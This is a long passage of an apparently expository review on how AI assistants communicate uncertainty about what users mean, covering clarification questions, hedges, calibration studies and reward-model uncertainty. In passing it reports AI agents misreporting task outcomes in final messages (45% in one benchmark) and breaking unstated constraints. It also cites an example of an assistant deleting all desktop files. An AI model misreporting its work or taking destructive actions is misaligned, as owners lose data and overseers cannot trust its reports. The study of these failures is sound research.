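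The best remedy depends on why people checked less, which the experiment can't settle. Everyone who answered questions also got a recommendation that followed their answers, so they may have checked less because the assistant had asked or because the plan visibly suited them. A researcher could separate the two effects by tailoring the plan without asking, or by asking and then ignoring the answer. If the fit is responsible, an assistant that knows its owner's habits well could make the owner just as careless without asking anything. Zheng and colleagues think both probably contribute, and they point out that real assistants normally ask questions and tailor their plans, so the warning applies either way.

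Nobody in the experiment had to live in the flat or use the lock, and people might check more carefully when the consequences are their own. But they may miss other kinds of mistakes even more often. The experiment used only broken requirements, which people could find by comparing the recommendation with a list on the same screen. In a pilot study, 21 people each saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its sources. Six found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error.

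### What developers tell their models

AI companies have to give their models some rule about when to ask. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, included an example very close to the project files, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI (2025) told its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is a rough version of the value of information. In this passage, OpenAI left the model to decide what counts as appropriate, which is the hard part.

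OpenAI published a revised version of the document on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models have to go beyond the instructions they receive and understand what people intend. The new version covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand someone's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It also says models should be truthful about their uncertainty.

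Memory can make a question unnecessary. If the owner said "clear out" last spring and meant "archive", that is much better evidence of what they mean now than how other people use the phrase. But if the assistant relies on that memory without saying so, the owner won't know there was any doubt and can't point out that this year is different. The assistant should mention the memory: "I'll archive these, as you asked me to last spring."

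A written rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. Deciding whether to interrupt someone is often a difficult case.

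In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues recognise that waiting for a person can hold up a long task, so they want Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime or to make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. They think a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. An assistant following this advice could send the owner its question and then list which project files are drafts, since it may need the list later and making it doesn't change any files. It would not delete anything until the owner replied.

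### The project files as a question

A good question for the owner would be: "I know which projects you mean, but I'm not sure what you meant by 'clear out'. Should I move the files to the archive, delete only the drafts, delete everything, or do something else? There's no backup, so rebuilding deleted files could take a day. I haven't changed anything yet."

The first sentence prevents the misunderstanding about the dishes, because the owner won't think the assistant is also unsure which projects are old. The options are all about the same point, so even a one-word reply is clear. "Something else" lets the owner mention a wish the assistant hasn't thought of. The warning about the backup shows why the question is worth answering.

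A bad question would be, "Shall I go ahead and clear out the old project files by Friday?" An owner who wants the files archived will say yes, and so will an owner who wants them deleted. The answer can't change what the assistant does, so the information has no value and the question wastes the owner's time. It may even do harm, because the owner now thinks they have agreed on a plan and may not look at it closely.

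"Should I archive the projects that ended before March, or delete the drafts from all of them?" sounds more precise but has the same fault as the robot's question about the dishes. The two options differ in which projects they cover and in what happens to the files. An owner who picks the first may want archiving, or may only want the recent projects left alone. The owner will also think the assistant doesn't know which projects are old, even if it does.

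An open question, such as "What would you like me to do with the old project files?", avoids suggesting false doubts. But the owner thought the original instruction was clear and may repeat it. A full answer takes 3 minutes to get and saves 4.5 minutes on average. If one owner in three replies "clear them out, as I said", the average saving falls to 3 minutes, and asking no longer saves time overall.

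The same question may go to an office manager who doesn't know what the owner wants, so it should include "I don't know" as an option, as the robot's questions did in the in-person studies. Otherwise the manager may guess, and the assistant will treat the guess as the owner's decision.

Even the owner can pick "delete everything" by accident. Suppose that in 10 out of 100 such requests the owner wants everything deleted and says so, and that in one more the owner picks that option by mistake. A reply of "delete everything" is then right 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time. That is too low if there is no backup, because the assistant should then be more than 99.4% sure before it deletes the files without asking again.

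So the assistant should follow up with a question like those that Zheng and colleagues propose: "You chose to delete everything. That includes the signed contracts and the final plans. Is that right?" If the reply is "archive", the assistant can go ahead without a second question. A mistaken reply would waste at most 15 minutes, so with a 1% chance of a mistake, the average loss would be at most nine seconds, while another question would take three minutes.

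## Whether the system knows when it has misunderstood

The assistant can only tell the owner about doubts it has. Suppose it is almost certain that "clear out" means "archive", but the owner meant "delete the drafts". If it gives its confidence as a percentage, the number will be too high. If it uses a phrase, the wording will be too strong, and if it uses the ten pictures, most will show the wrong folder. It also won't ask a question, because it sees no need for one. Presenting doubts well doesn't help either if the assistant is unsure about the wrong things.

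Many of the experiments so far avoided this problem because the researchers supplied a good signal, which a real assistant has to produce itself. The salting game used a correct chance of frost, and the robot with the mug always named the right feature.

### A puzzle with 24 pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies both a model's doubt about what a person meant and the decisions people make when told of that doubt. In its puzzle, a person called the Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. An AI model called the Worker has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and can't see the target. The Helper describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the Worker puts one on a board that the Helper can't see. If the Worker has two pink spirals, it faces a small version of the problem with "clear out", because the Helper knows exactly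 which piece they want but the description fits both.

The researchers went through recorded games and marked by hand which piece the Helper had meant. The Worker was GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and it chose the right piece on 53% of 554 turns. They compared three measures of its confidence in the piece it chose:

- The raw probability is the one the model gave to the piece's number as it wrote down its move.
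- The corrected probability starts from the same figures but flattens them by a fixed amount, which the researchers had worked out on separate data.
- The stated belief comes from a separate request, in which the model saw the same game and gave each of the 24 pieces a probability without making a move.

| Measure | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 97% | 44 points | 0.64 |
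| Corrected probability | 53% | 16 points | 0.62 |
| Stated belief | 55% | 15 points | 0.65 |

The raw probability would badly mislead an overseer, since the model was 97% sure on average but right about half the time. The other two measures remove most of this overconfidence. But the differences in AUROC are too small to be significant, so asking the model for its belief improved its calibration without making it better at picking out its mistakes. Even the best AUROC, 0.65, is not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

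### Vague words and look-alike pieces

To find out what affects the stated belief, the researchers replayed turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, changing one thing at a time. They first varied the instruction, from one that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern to one that said only "Place the next piece." From the most specific instruction to the vaguest, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated belief rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. An even guess among 16 pieces has an entropy of 4 bits, so the belief did reflect how little information the vaguest instruction gave. But the belief was too spread out for the most specific instruction, because 1.9 bits is roughly an even guess among four pieces, and that instruction gave the number of the right one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also became much more likely to make no move as the instructions got vaguer.

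Next, the researchers kept the instruction fixed and changed the pieces. The error rate rose from 19% when the target was the only piece of its kind to 50% when it lay among five close look-alikes. Entropy hardly rose, with an increase per step about a fifth as large as with vaguer wording, and the models mostly didn't hold back more often.

This happened because the model didn't spread its belief across the look-alikes. With images, the piece the model rated most likely changed on 38% of turns when the look-alikes were added, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. The model was nearly as confident in the new piece as it had been in the old one.

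An owner might have one folder called "Harbour" and another called "Harbour (old)". A vague instruction such as "tidy up" may well make the assistant unsure, but "Clear out the Harbour folder" sounds specific, so the assistant could choose the wrong folder with its usual confidence.

Making the task easier didn't reliably reduce the models' stated uncertainty. When text descriptions of the pieces replaced images, the share of correct moves rose by about 13 percentage points for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but GPT-5 reported slightly more uncertainty.

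An assistant may not know all the things an instruction could mean, whereas the Worker in the puzzle has every possible piece in front of it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) separate the ambiguity in a question from the ambiguity that a particular model can detect. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film has one answer and no reason for doubt, even though the question is still ambiguous. On a collection of such questions, larger models tended to know more of the valid answers, but even the strongest knew far from all of them.

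Tang and colleagues also propose a way to find out which answers a model knows. The model lists every plausible answer, and repeats this several times. For each answer, it writes a version of the question that has only that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?", and then answers the new question several times. The answer stays on the list if the model reliably returns to it. A developer could try something similar with "clear out" by having the assistant rewrite the instruction for each reading and checking that the rewritten instruction leads back to the same plan. This would remove readings that the assistant can't make sense of, but it wouldn't add "move the files to another drive" if the assistant had never listed it.

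### Doubt that the model keeps to itself

A model can also be uncertain without expressing it. In the puzzle with images, GPT-4.1 responded with a clarification request to 3.5% of the Helper's instructions, GPT-5.5 to 6.2%, and GPT-5 to 16.7%. GPT-5's requests tended to come at sensible points, on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had gone wrong and 11% of those where the Worker had gone right. With text descriptions, GPT-5 requested clarification more often, but the difference between the two kinds of turn was no longer significant.

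Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar reluctance in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of them. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The title somewhat overstates what the models knew, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from a general tendency to say yes.

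Two benchmarks from October 2026 test newer models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 computer tasks. It runs each task with full instructions and with versions that leave something out or make it ambiguous. The table covers the versions with something missing. A failure counts as avoidable if the same system would probably not have made it with full instructions.

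| Missing from the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Share of avoidable failures in which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 37.0% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| A constraint, such as which data is off limits | 4.9% | 4.2% |

An agent gets stuck when it doesn't know what to produce, which gives it a good reason to ask, but it can finish a task without knowing about a rule. When the instructions left out the constraint, the agents finished 77.5% of their runs, about the same as with full instructions, and every finished run broke the unstated rule. Similarly, if the owner doesn't say to keep the signed contracts, the assistant will probably not ask, and the owner can't tell from its silence whether the contracts are safe.

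The rates also depended on the software that connects a model to its tools. With one of the four programs tested, the agents asked in 27% of runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, compared with 9–11% with the other three. So a developer may be able to change how often a system asks without changing the model.

Timing also matters, because an assistant that first asks halfway through clearing out a folder could already have deleted half of it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, the first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

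The other October benchmark, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to play 44 users, who described 74 web tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%.

Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't significantly change its average completion score on the users' requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. Making a model ask more won't help much if it can't identify what information is missing. The simulated users were also partly responsible for the result, because 78% of their answers added details that weren't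 in the task and 9% contradicted it.

The results were more encouraging on how the models described their own work. Across all nine models, the final message misreported the outcome in 45% of the information tasks where a model lost points because of how the user phrased the request, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 12% for GPT-6 Astra. But neither benchmark had the models state a belief about what the user meant, so there is no newer AUROC to compare with those from the puzzle.

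### What people did with the hedges

Poelitz and colleagues then tested how a Helper would respond to the Worker's doubt. They recruited 210 adults in the UK and assigned each to one of five groups. Participants read a recorded game up to one of the Worker's moves and judged how likely the Worker was to have chosen the right piece. They also said whether they would accept the move, have the Worker change it, ask for an explanation, or give a more specific instruction.

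Everyone saw the same moves. One group saw the Worker's original messages, which often just repeated the Helper's words. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed. For a third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to add a hedge to the description on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. A fourth group saw the same hedge whenever the entropy of the model's stated belief was above a cut-off. The last group saw the original messages and the board.

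| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges placed using the right answers | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges placed by the model's belief | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The description helped because they could compare the piece with what they had asked for. This didn't require the model to be uncertain, since the person did the checking. An assistant can get the same benefit by writing "I'll move all 14 files in the Harbour folder to the archive" instead of "I'll clear out the old files."

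The researchers' well-placed hedges helped further, and people who saw them did about as well as people who could see the board. The model's own hedges were much less useful than the researchers'. People who saw the model's hedges accepted only 10 percentage points more of the right moves than of the wrong ones, compared with 21 points for the description alone and 37 for the researchers' hedges. The gap between the model's hedges and the description alone could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the model's hedges did any harm.

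The model hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. About 64% of all the moves in this part of the study were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, while people who saw only the description accepted 87% of the same moves. As in the medical experiment with "I'm not sure, but…", a hedge lowered acceptance whether or not the system had made a mistake.

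The hedges may also have led people to trust the model more when it didn't hedge. When the model was wrong and didn't hedge, people accepted 62% of its moves, compared with 56% with the description alone. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but designers should watch for this effect.

The test put the model's hedges at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers used only the first two puzzles of each game, on which the Worker chose the right piece 36% of the time and the AUROC of its stated belief fell from 0.65 to 0.5, which is chance level. So the fourth group shows what happens when a system's hedges are unrelated to whether it is wrong. Hedges based on a somewhat informative signal might have helped a little. When Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's phrases to an internal probability that tracked its accuracy, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong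 ones.

Participants also judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences. In a live game, someone who asked for an explanation would have got one, and an unwarranted hedge might have caused only a short delay. The researchers' hedges, however, make the format look better than it would in practice, because no real system can hedge only on its mistakes.

People rated the game as less smooth in the versions that helped them most. The average rating for smoothness was 4.1 out of 5 with the original message, 3.3 with the researchers' hedges, and 3.0 when people could see the board.

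### How many cases a weak hedge flags

Poelitz and colleagues also calculated how well a rule for hedging would work on ordinary turns. The rule is to hedge whenever the entropy of the belief is at or above its median. With images, it worked best for GPT-5.5, catching 68% of the wrong moves but also flagging 41% of the right ones.

Suppose an assistant with those rates handles 1,000 requests and misunderstands 200 of them.

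| | Misunderstood | Understood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 136 | 328 | 464 |
| No hedge | 64 | 472 | 536 |

The chance of a misunderstanding is 20% overall, 29% when the system hedges and 12% when it doesn't. Whether the owner can use this difference depends on how serious a mistake would be. If checking a plan takes three minutes, checking the 464 hedged plans takes 1,392 minutes and catches 136 mistakes, or about 10 minutes per mistake. Checking the other 536 takes 1,608 minutes and catches 64, or about 25 minutes per mistake.

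The hedge is therefore useful only when a mistake would lose the owner between 10 and 25 minutes. For smaller losses, the owner shouldn't check any plans, and for larger ones, the owner should check all of them. Wrongly archiving the project files loses 10 to 15 minutes, so checking only the hedged plans is barely worthwhile. Wrongly deleting everything loses 500 minutes, so the owner should check every plan to delete everything, whether or not the system hedges.

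A more accurate hedge would help with a much wider range of mistakes. If it caught 90% of misunderstandings and flagged only 10% of correct interpretations, it would be useful for any mistake that would waste between about 4 and 111 minutes.

A weak hedge also produces a larger share of false alarms as the assistant improves. If the assistant misunderstood only 50 of the 1,000 requests, the same rates would give 34 deserved hedges and about 390 undeserved ones, so 92% of the hedges would be false alarms. The students in the salting game mostly ignored the computer when just over half of its warnings were false alarms.

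### What reward models know about their own errors

A developer might hope for a better signal from a *reward model*, a model that companies train to predict which answers people will like and then use to train their assistants. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In the standard version, each answer gets a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

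P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. But 50% can mean that people are split between the two answers, or that the model's training data contained nothing like them. To distinguish these cases, the model needs a second figure for the uncertainty of each score.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of getting that figure. One method trains 20 small scoring units on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. Suppose their scores average 2.0 for A, give or take 0.5, and 1.0 for B, give or take 0.3. The ranges don't overlap, so the model counts as confident that A is better. If A's score were 2.0 give or take 1.0, the ranges would overlap and the model would count as unsure. The other three methods train several lightly modified copies of a model, switch off random parts of a single model,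 or use a statistical approximation for its last layer.

*RewardUQ* found that no method of estimating uncertainty performed best across all the models and training data. The choice of starting model mattered more, and methods that leave the underlying model unchanged did much better if it had already been tuned to predict preferences. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence. It did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better assistants.

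*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports similar results on three human preference datasets. Using the estimates to pick out reliable scores generally worked better than picking at random, but the benefit varied by dataset and measure. The paper's own method did best.

Part of the difficulty comes from the training data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the usual training method keeps only which answer was preferred. A 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one, which harms the model's calibration. The paper suggests keeping the strength of each preference and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

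Even a well-calibrated reward model of this kind would measure uncertainty about what the people who supplied the data tend to like, rather than about what the owner wants. The model in *RewardUQ* assumes that a single reward function lies behind everyone's judgments and treats disagreement as noise, so more data will shrink its uncertainty even if none of the data comes from this owner.

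## Whether findings about forecasts hold for preferences

Much of the evidence on numbers, words and pictures comes from people who were reading about storms, frost or the climate, and none of it concerned their own wishes. To apply it to an assistant that is unsure what its owner wants, one needs three premises:

1. People misread a certain format when it presents a forecast.
2. The cause lies in the reader or the format, and not in the weather.
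3. The same cause is at work when the format presents a guess about what someone wants.

If all three premises are true, people will misread the format in the new setting too. Experiments can establish the first directly. Supporting the second requires a comparison, such as the same storm drawn in two ways or the same word used about two subjects. The third is usually a matter of judgment.

In *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, Kale (2025) argues that reading a display can't be cleanly separated from valuing the outcomes, because what people stand to lose determines what they need to find out. Researchers therefore can't assume, as they often hope, that a result about bus times will hold for any forecast with the same sort of curve. For example, an owner with a good backup needs to look only at the most likely option, at 60%, while an owner whose files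 have no backup also needs to know about the 10% chance that the assistant should delete everything. This makes findings about decisions riskier to transfer than findings about reading, though neither kind is entirely safe to transfer.

### Findings that probably carry over

Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended. Budescu and colleagues found this in many languages with sentences about the climate, and Mandel and Irwin found something similar with a forecast about displaced civilians, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to climate or to English. A likely cause is that readers guess nearer the middle when they aren't sure how strong a word is. They would be just as unsure about "you very likely want these files archived", so the effect probably extends to statements about preferences. The files' owner may be a partial exception, because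 some readers of the climate sentences seem to have let their own opinions affect their answers, and an owner has a much firmer opinion about their own files.

People also mistake the size of a shape for the size of what it represents. Students did this more often when they saw a storm's possible paths as a cone than as separate tracks, so the mistake came from how the forecast was drawn. If an assistant drew its uncertainty about a client's monthly budget as a widening band, the client might think the assistant expected spending to rise. This finding doesn't apply to a list of three options, because a list doesn't use size to show uncertainty.

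The students who judged a rig by whether a track crossed it were looking only for what they had been told to care about. An owner who searches ten pictures of a folder for the budget file would do the same.

Nobody has tested these three effects on guesses about what a person wants, so all of this is inference. However, a related effect has appeared in both settings. Hedges led people to reject some correct medical answers and some correct guesses about which puzzle piece someone meant.

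The main warning from the salting game is harder to apply to preferences. Students left the roads unsalted at a 20% chance of frost because they misjudged when salt was worth its price. An office manager deciding whether to phone the owner faces a similar choice, but a call may also be embarrassing or welcome, and the manager could call too readily or not readily enough.

### The nearest test so far

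Belsare, Karimi and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026). Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a games controller while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In one version, the robot gave no sign of its guess. In others, a screen outlined the most likely object or showed a confidence score for every object, or a voice gave similar information, such as "I am 60 percent confident you want to grasp the bottle."

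With every format, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than when the robot communicated nothing. There was no significant difference between the formats, so the study gave no evidence that the full set of scores helped more than a box around the top guess. Which format people liked best depended on the task. When they were putting groceries on shelves, 52% liked the full visual scores best, but only 16% did when they were sorting recycling on a cluttered table. One participant said of the recycling task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

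These results don't show that the format hardly matters. The researchers had assigned the goals, so participants knew what they wanted and could correct the robot at once by moving the stick. Someone in that position can tell whether the top guess is right, so the other scores add little. Belsare and colleagues also didn't measure what people took 60% to mean, and they penalized no mistake more heavily than another. Even their fullest spoken version named only objects with a confidence above 40%. Under that rule, the owner of the project files would have heard only about archiving.

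### When the reader knows the answer

The owner of the files can decide what happens to them, whereas a Gulf Coast resident can't decide where a hurricane will go, so misreading a percentage does the owner less harm. Whether owners take "probably" to mean 60% or 90%, they can tell whether archiving is what they wanted. They mainly have to notice that the assistant is in doubt, and about what. The finding that most people never open a table behind a link may therefore matter more for owners than the finding that people read "likely" as 67%.

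People who know what they want can't always put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries, with real money at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's later choices when it saw their earlier choices, and 71% when it saw their instructions instead. Just two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they were about as useful as the full set of choices, which suggests that people had trouble expressing their preferences.

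When Ellis and Huang had people pick one of the two agents to act for them, people picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. The three-point gap is small, though, and about a quarter of people did better with written instructions.

Peng and colleagues found a larger difference with app screens. Twelve new users compared screens that different methods had chosen for them. The method that learned from eight of their own comparisons won 60% of its contests, while one that relied on their written description won 51%.

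The owner can often resolve the system's uncertainty, but might do so more reliably by choosing from three folders than by describing the right one. The format therefore matters again, because the owner has to understand the three folders before choosing one.

### Wishes that form in the asking

A display of what someone might want can change what they want, whereas a hurricane map doesn't change the hurricane's course. The display can have this effect because people often have no ready preference and work one out when asked. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people gave systematically different answers when asked in two ways that should have been equivalent.

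In one study, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

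Slovic explains that asking people to price a gamble makes them focus on the amounts of money, while asking them to choose between gambles makes them think more about the chance of winning. This is a reason to be careful about showing an owner "archiving: about 4.5 minutes, asking: 3 minutes". The owner may give time more weight than usual and forget that they didn't want the contracts in a shared archive. The gambling experiments varied how people answered rather than what a display showed them, so applying their results to displays is also an extrapolation.

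*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes any attempt to learn what someone prefers as an intervention in how that preference forms. It cites research in which making a choice changed people's later preferences mostly when their earlier ones were weak or uncertain. Weak preferences are also hard to predict, so an assistant is likely to ask about the preferences that its question can most easily change.

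People don't always make the same choice when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

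Carelessness alone could produce that figure. Suppose someone has a perfectly stable preference but picks the wrong answer by mistake with probability e. Leaving ties aside, they make the same choice twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, which has a probability of

(1 − e)² + e²

If e is 20%, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A repeat test can't distinguish someone who keeps changing their mind from someone who misclicks one time in five.

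*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that carelessness doesn't fully explain why people's ratings are inconsistent. Even people who had passed attention checks gave inconsistent ratings, and the inconsistency varied with the wording and the subject. In one dataset, people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who construct a preference on the spot from people who have no opinion and answer out of politeness. An assistant can learn something only from the first group's answers.

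*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) says that designers usually treat a reversed choice as noise, although the person may be undecided or may have changed their aim. Concluding that the person's preferences are unstable can be just as hasty. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that every test it considers for stable preferences also depends on other assumptions. A failed test may therefore mean that one of those assumptions was wrong.

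People's preferences also shift only so easily. In the experiments that Slovic reviews, reversals between bets fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were, for example, a restaurant dinner instead of money. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon (2008) found that changes in people's preferences during a decision had faded a week later, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. An owner who has tidied up finished projects every spring for ten years probably won't change their mind because of a display. But someone could still approve a deletion during a shift that lasts only 15 minutes.

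People's preferences may look more stable when they can see their earlier answers. Peng and colleagues had 13 people review the 106 pairs of app screens that had split the group most evenly. For each pair, participants saw their earlier choice, wrote a reason and could change their mind. They kept 92.7% of their choices. This may show that their tastes were stable, or that people tend to defend a choice once they have to explain it. An assistant that writes "I'll archive these, as you asked me to last spring" could likewise get agreement by reminding the user of an earlier choice.

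Telling an owner what they probably want can lead them to want it, which makes the assistant's guesses hard to test. If an owner with no strong view reads "you probably want these archived" and comes to want that, the assistant will seem to have guessed well. Researchers therefore have to find out what people want before showing them the display.

### Wishes without a scale

Forecasters can draw a cone for a storm because each of its possible positions is a point on a map. An assistant may be unsure whether a user wants it to archive the files in a folder, delete the drafts or delete everything, and these options have no natural order. A designer could order them by how many files remain in the folder, but archiving and deleting everything would then look the same because both leave it empty. A range can mislead even when the scale is sensible. If the assistant thinks the user is equally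 likely to want every file kept or every file deleted, the middle of its range is to delete half the files, which the user doesn't want in either case.

People also disagree about which scale matters. Peng and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one app screen to another. Two participants who both liked images disagreed about whether a screen should be easy to read or look polished. Slovic quotes a suggestion that people may have goals with no common measure, in which case there is nothing for them to maximise. In one experiment Slovic reviews, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher price per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

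The findings about cones therefore apply only to wishes that lie on a scale, such as how old a project must be before it counts as old, how much to spend, or how far to stay from a laptop. Most of what researchers have learned about percentages, probability words and sets of examples still applies, because those formats don't need a scale. Forecasts don't always suit a single band either, as the split over Hurricane Ian's path showed.

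### Checking past guesses

An assistant often never learns whether it guessed right, whereas a weather service finds out the next morning whether it froze, and the students in the salting game found out after every decision. The owner may not have looked in the folder yet, or may have put up with a mistake. Even approval doesn't prove the guess was right, since people often accept faulty recommendations.

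The rate of serious mistakes is the hardest to check. For files without a backup, the standard is that the assistant's plans to delete everything go wrong less than 0.6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, the assistant would need about 500 such plans in a row without a mistake (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05), and no owner will ever give it that many chances.

An owner who gets no feedback can't learn that the assistant is right only 50% of the time when it says "70%". Findings about first impressions, such as what people take "likely" to mean, should therefore transfer to preferences better than findings about trust that people built up over 60 or 120 nights of feedback.

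A developer can create some of the missing record. Ellis and Huang had an AI predict the choices of people who didn't know their choices would be used as a test. An assistant could likewise write down its probabilities before it asks a question and compare them with the answer. Because it mostly asks when it is unsure, it should also ask about a few requests where it is certain. If it asked about one in 50 of those, at three minutes a question, the average delay would be under four seconds per request. But the owner's answers will contain some mistakes. If 20% of them are wrong, an assistant that knew the owner's true preferences would match only 80% of the answers, and a stated confidence of 95% would look like overconfidence.

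### When the overseer serves someone else

Most of these differences shrink when the overseer isn't the principal. Suppose a manager at a travel firm checks the bookings that an AI agent makes for clients. The manager can't find out what a client wants by thinking about it, because the client's wish is a fact about the world, much like tomorrow's weather. Showing the manager the AI's uncertainty won't change what the client wants unless the manager passes it on to the client. The manager also sees hundreds of bookings and hears about some of the bad ones, which gives them at least a partial record of outcomes.

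A misreading also does more harm here. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a client wants a particular hotel and writes "very likely". The booking is non-refundable, so a mistake would cost the client $200, and phoning the client costs $20 of the manager's time. The expected loss without a call is $10, so the manager should approve the booking. If the manager reads "very likely" as 86%, as the typical reader of the climate sentences did, the expected loss seems to be $28 and the manager phones unnecessarily. The same misreading by the client would do no harm, because the client knows whether it is the right hotel.

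Even here, the comparison with forecasts is imperfect, because the manager can phone the client and ask. The client may also form a preference during the call, influenced by how the manager words the question. And the manager's interests may differ from the client's. Kale discusses organisations in which one person passes evidence to another and each has their own interests, as when a school district recommends a curriculum to a head teacher. Suppose the agent is only 80% sure of the hotel. The client's expected loss is $40, so a call is worthwhile. If the firm would lose only $50 in goodwill from a wrong booking, its own expected loss is $10, and a manager who thinks only of the firm won't phone, even if the display is perfectly clear.

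Managers may also guess that clients want what the managers themselves would want, a temptation that someone reading a chance of frost doesn't face. People often disagreed about app screens, which suggests that a manager's own taste is a poor substitute for the agent's evidence.

### An experiment that would test the transfer

A researcher could test the argument directly by keeping the probabilities, losses and formats the same and changing only what the probabilities are about. One group would play the owner of the project files, another a manager who approves plans for an owner, and a third a road crew. The crew would face three kinds of weather and choose among three responses, with the same losses as in the choices about files.

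The researcher needs to know what the owners want. A card could tell each owner what to want, much as Belsare and colleagues assigned goals. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a less artificial method from a robot study. People first saw three motions that fitted a known reward function, then answered ten questions about each of two tasks. Owners could likewise look at three folders tidied the way they are supposed to want.

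In each round, the assistant would have one of three equally common, well-calibrated beliefs. Losses would be in points worth real money and would match the earlier table for the project files, except that asking would lose 6 points and wrongly deleting everything would lose 50. The second change is needed because a researcher cannot fairly charge a volunteer for eight hours of work.

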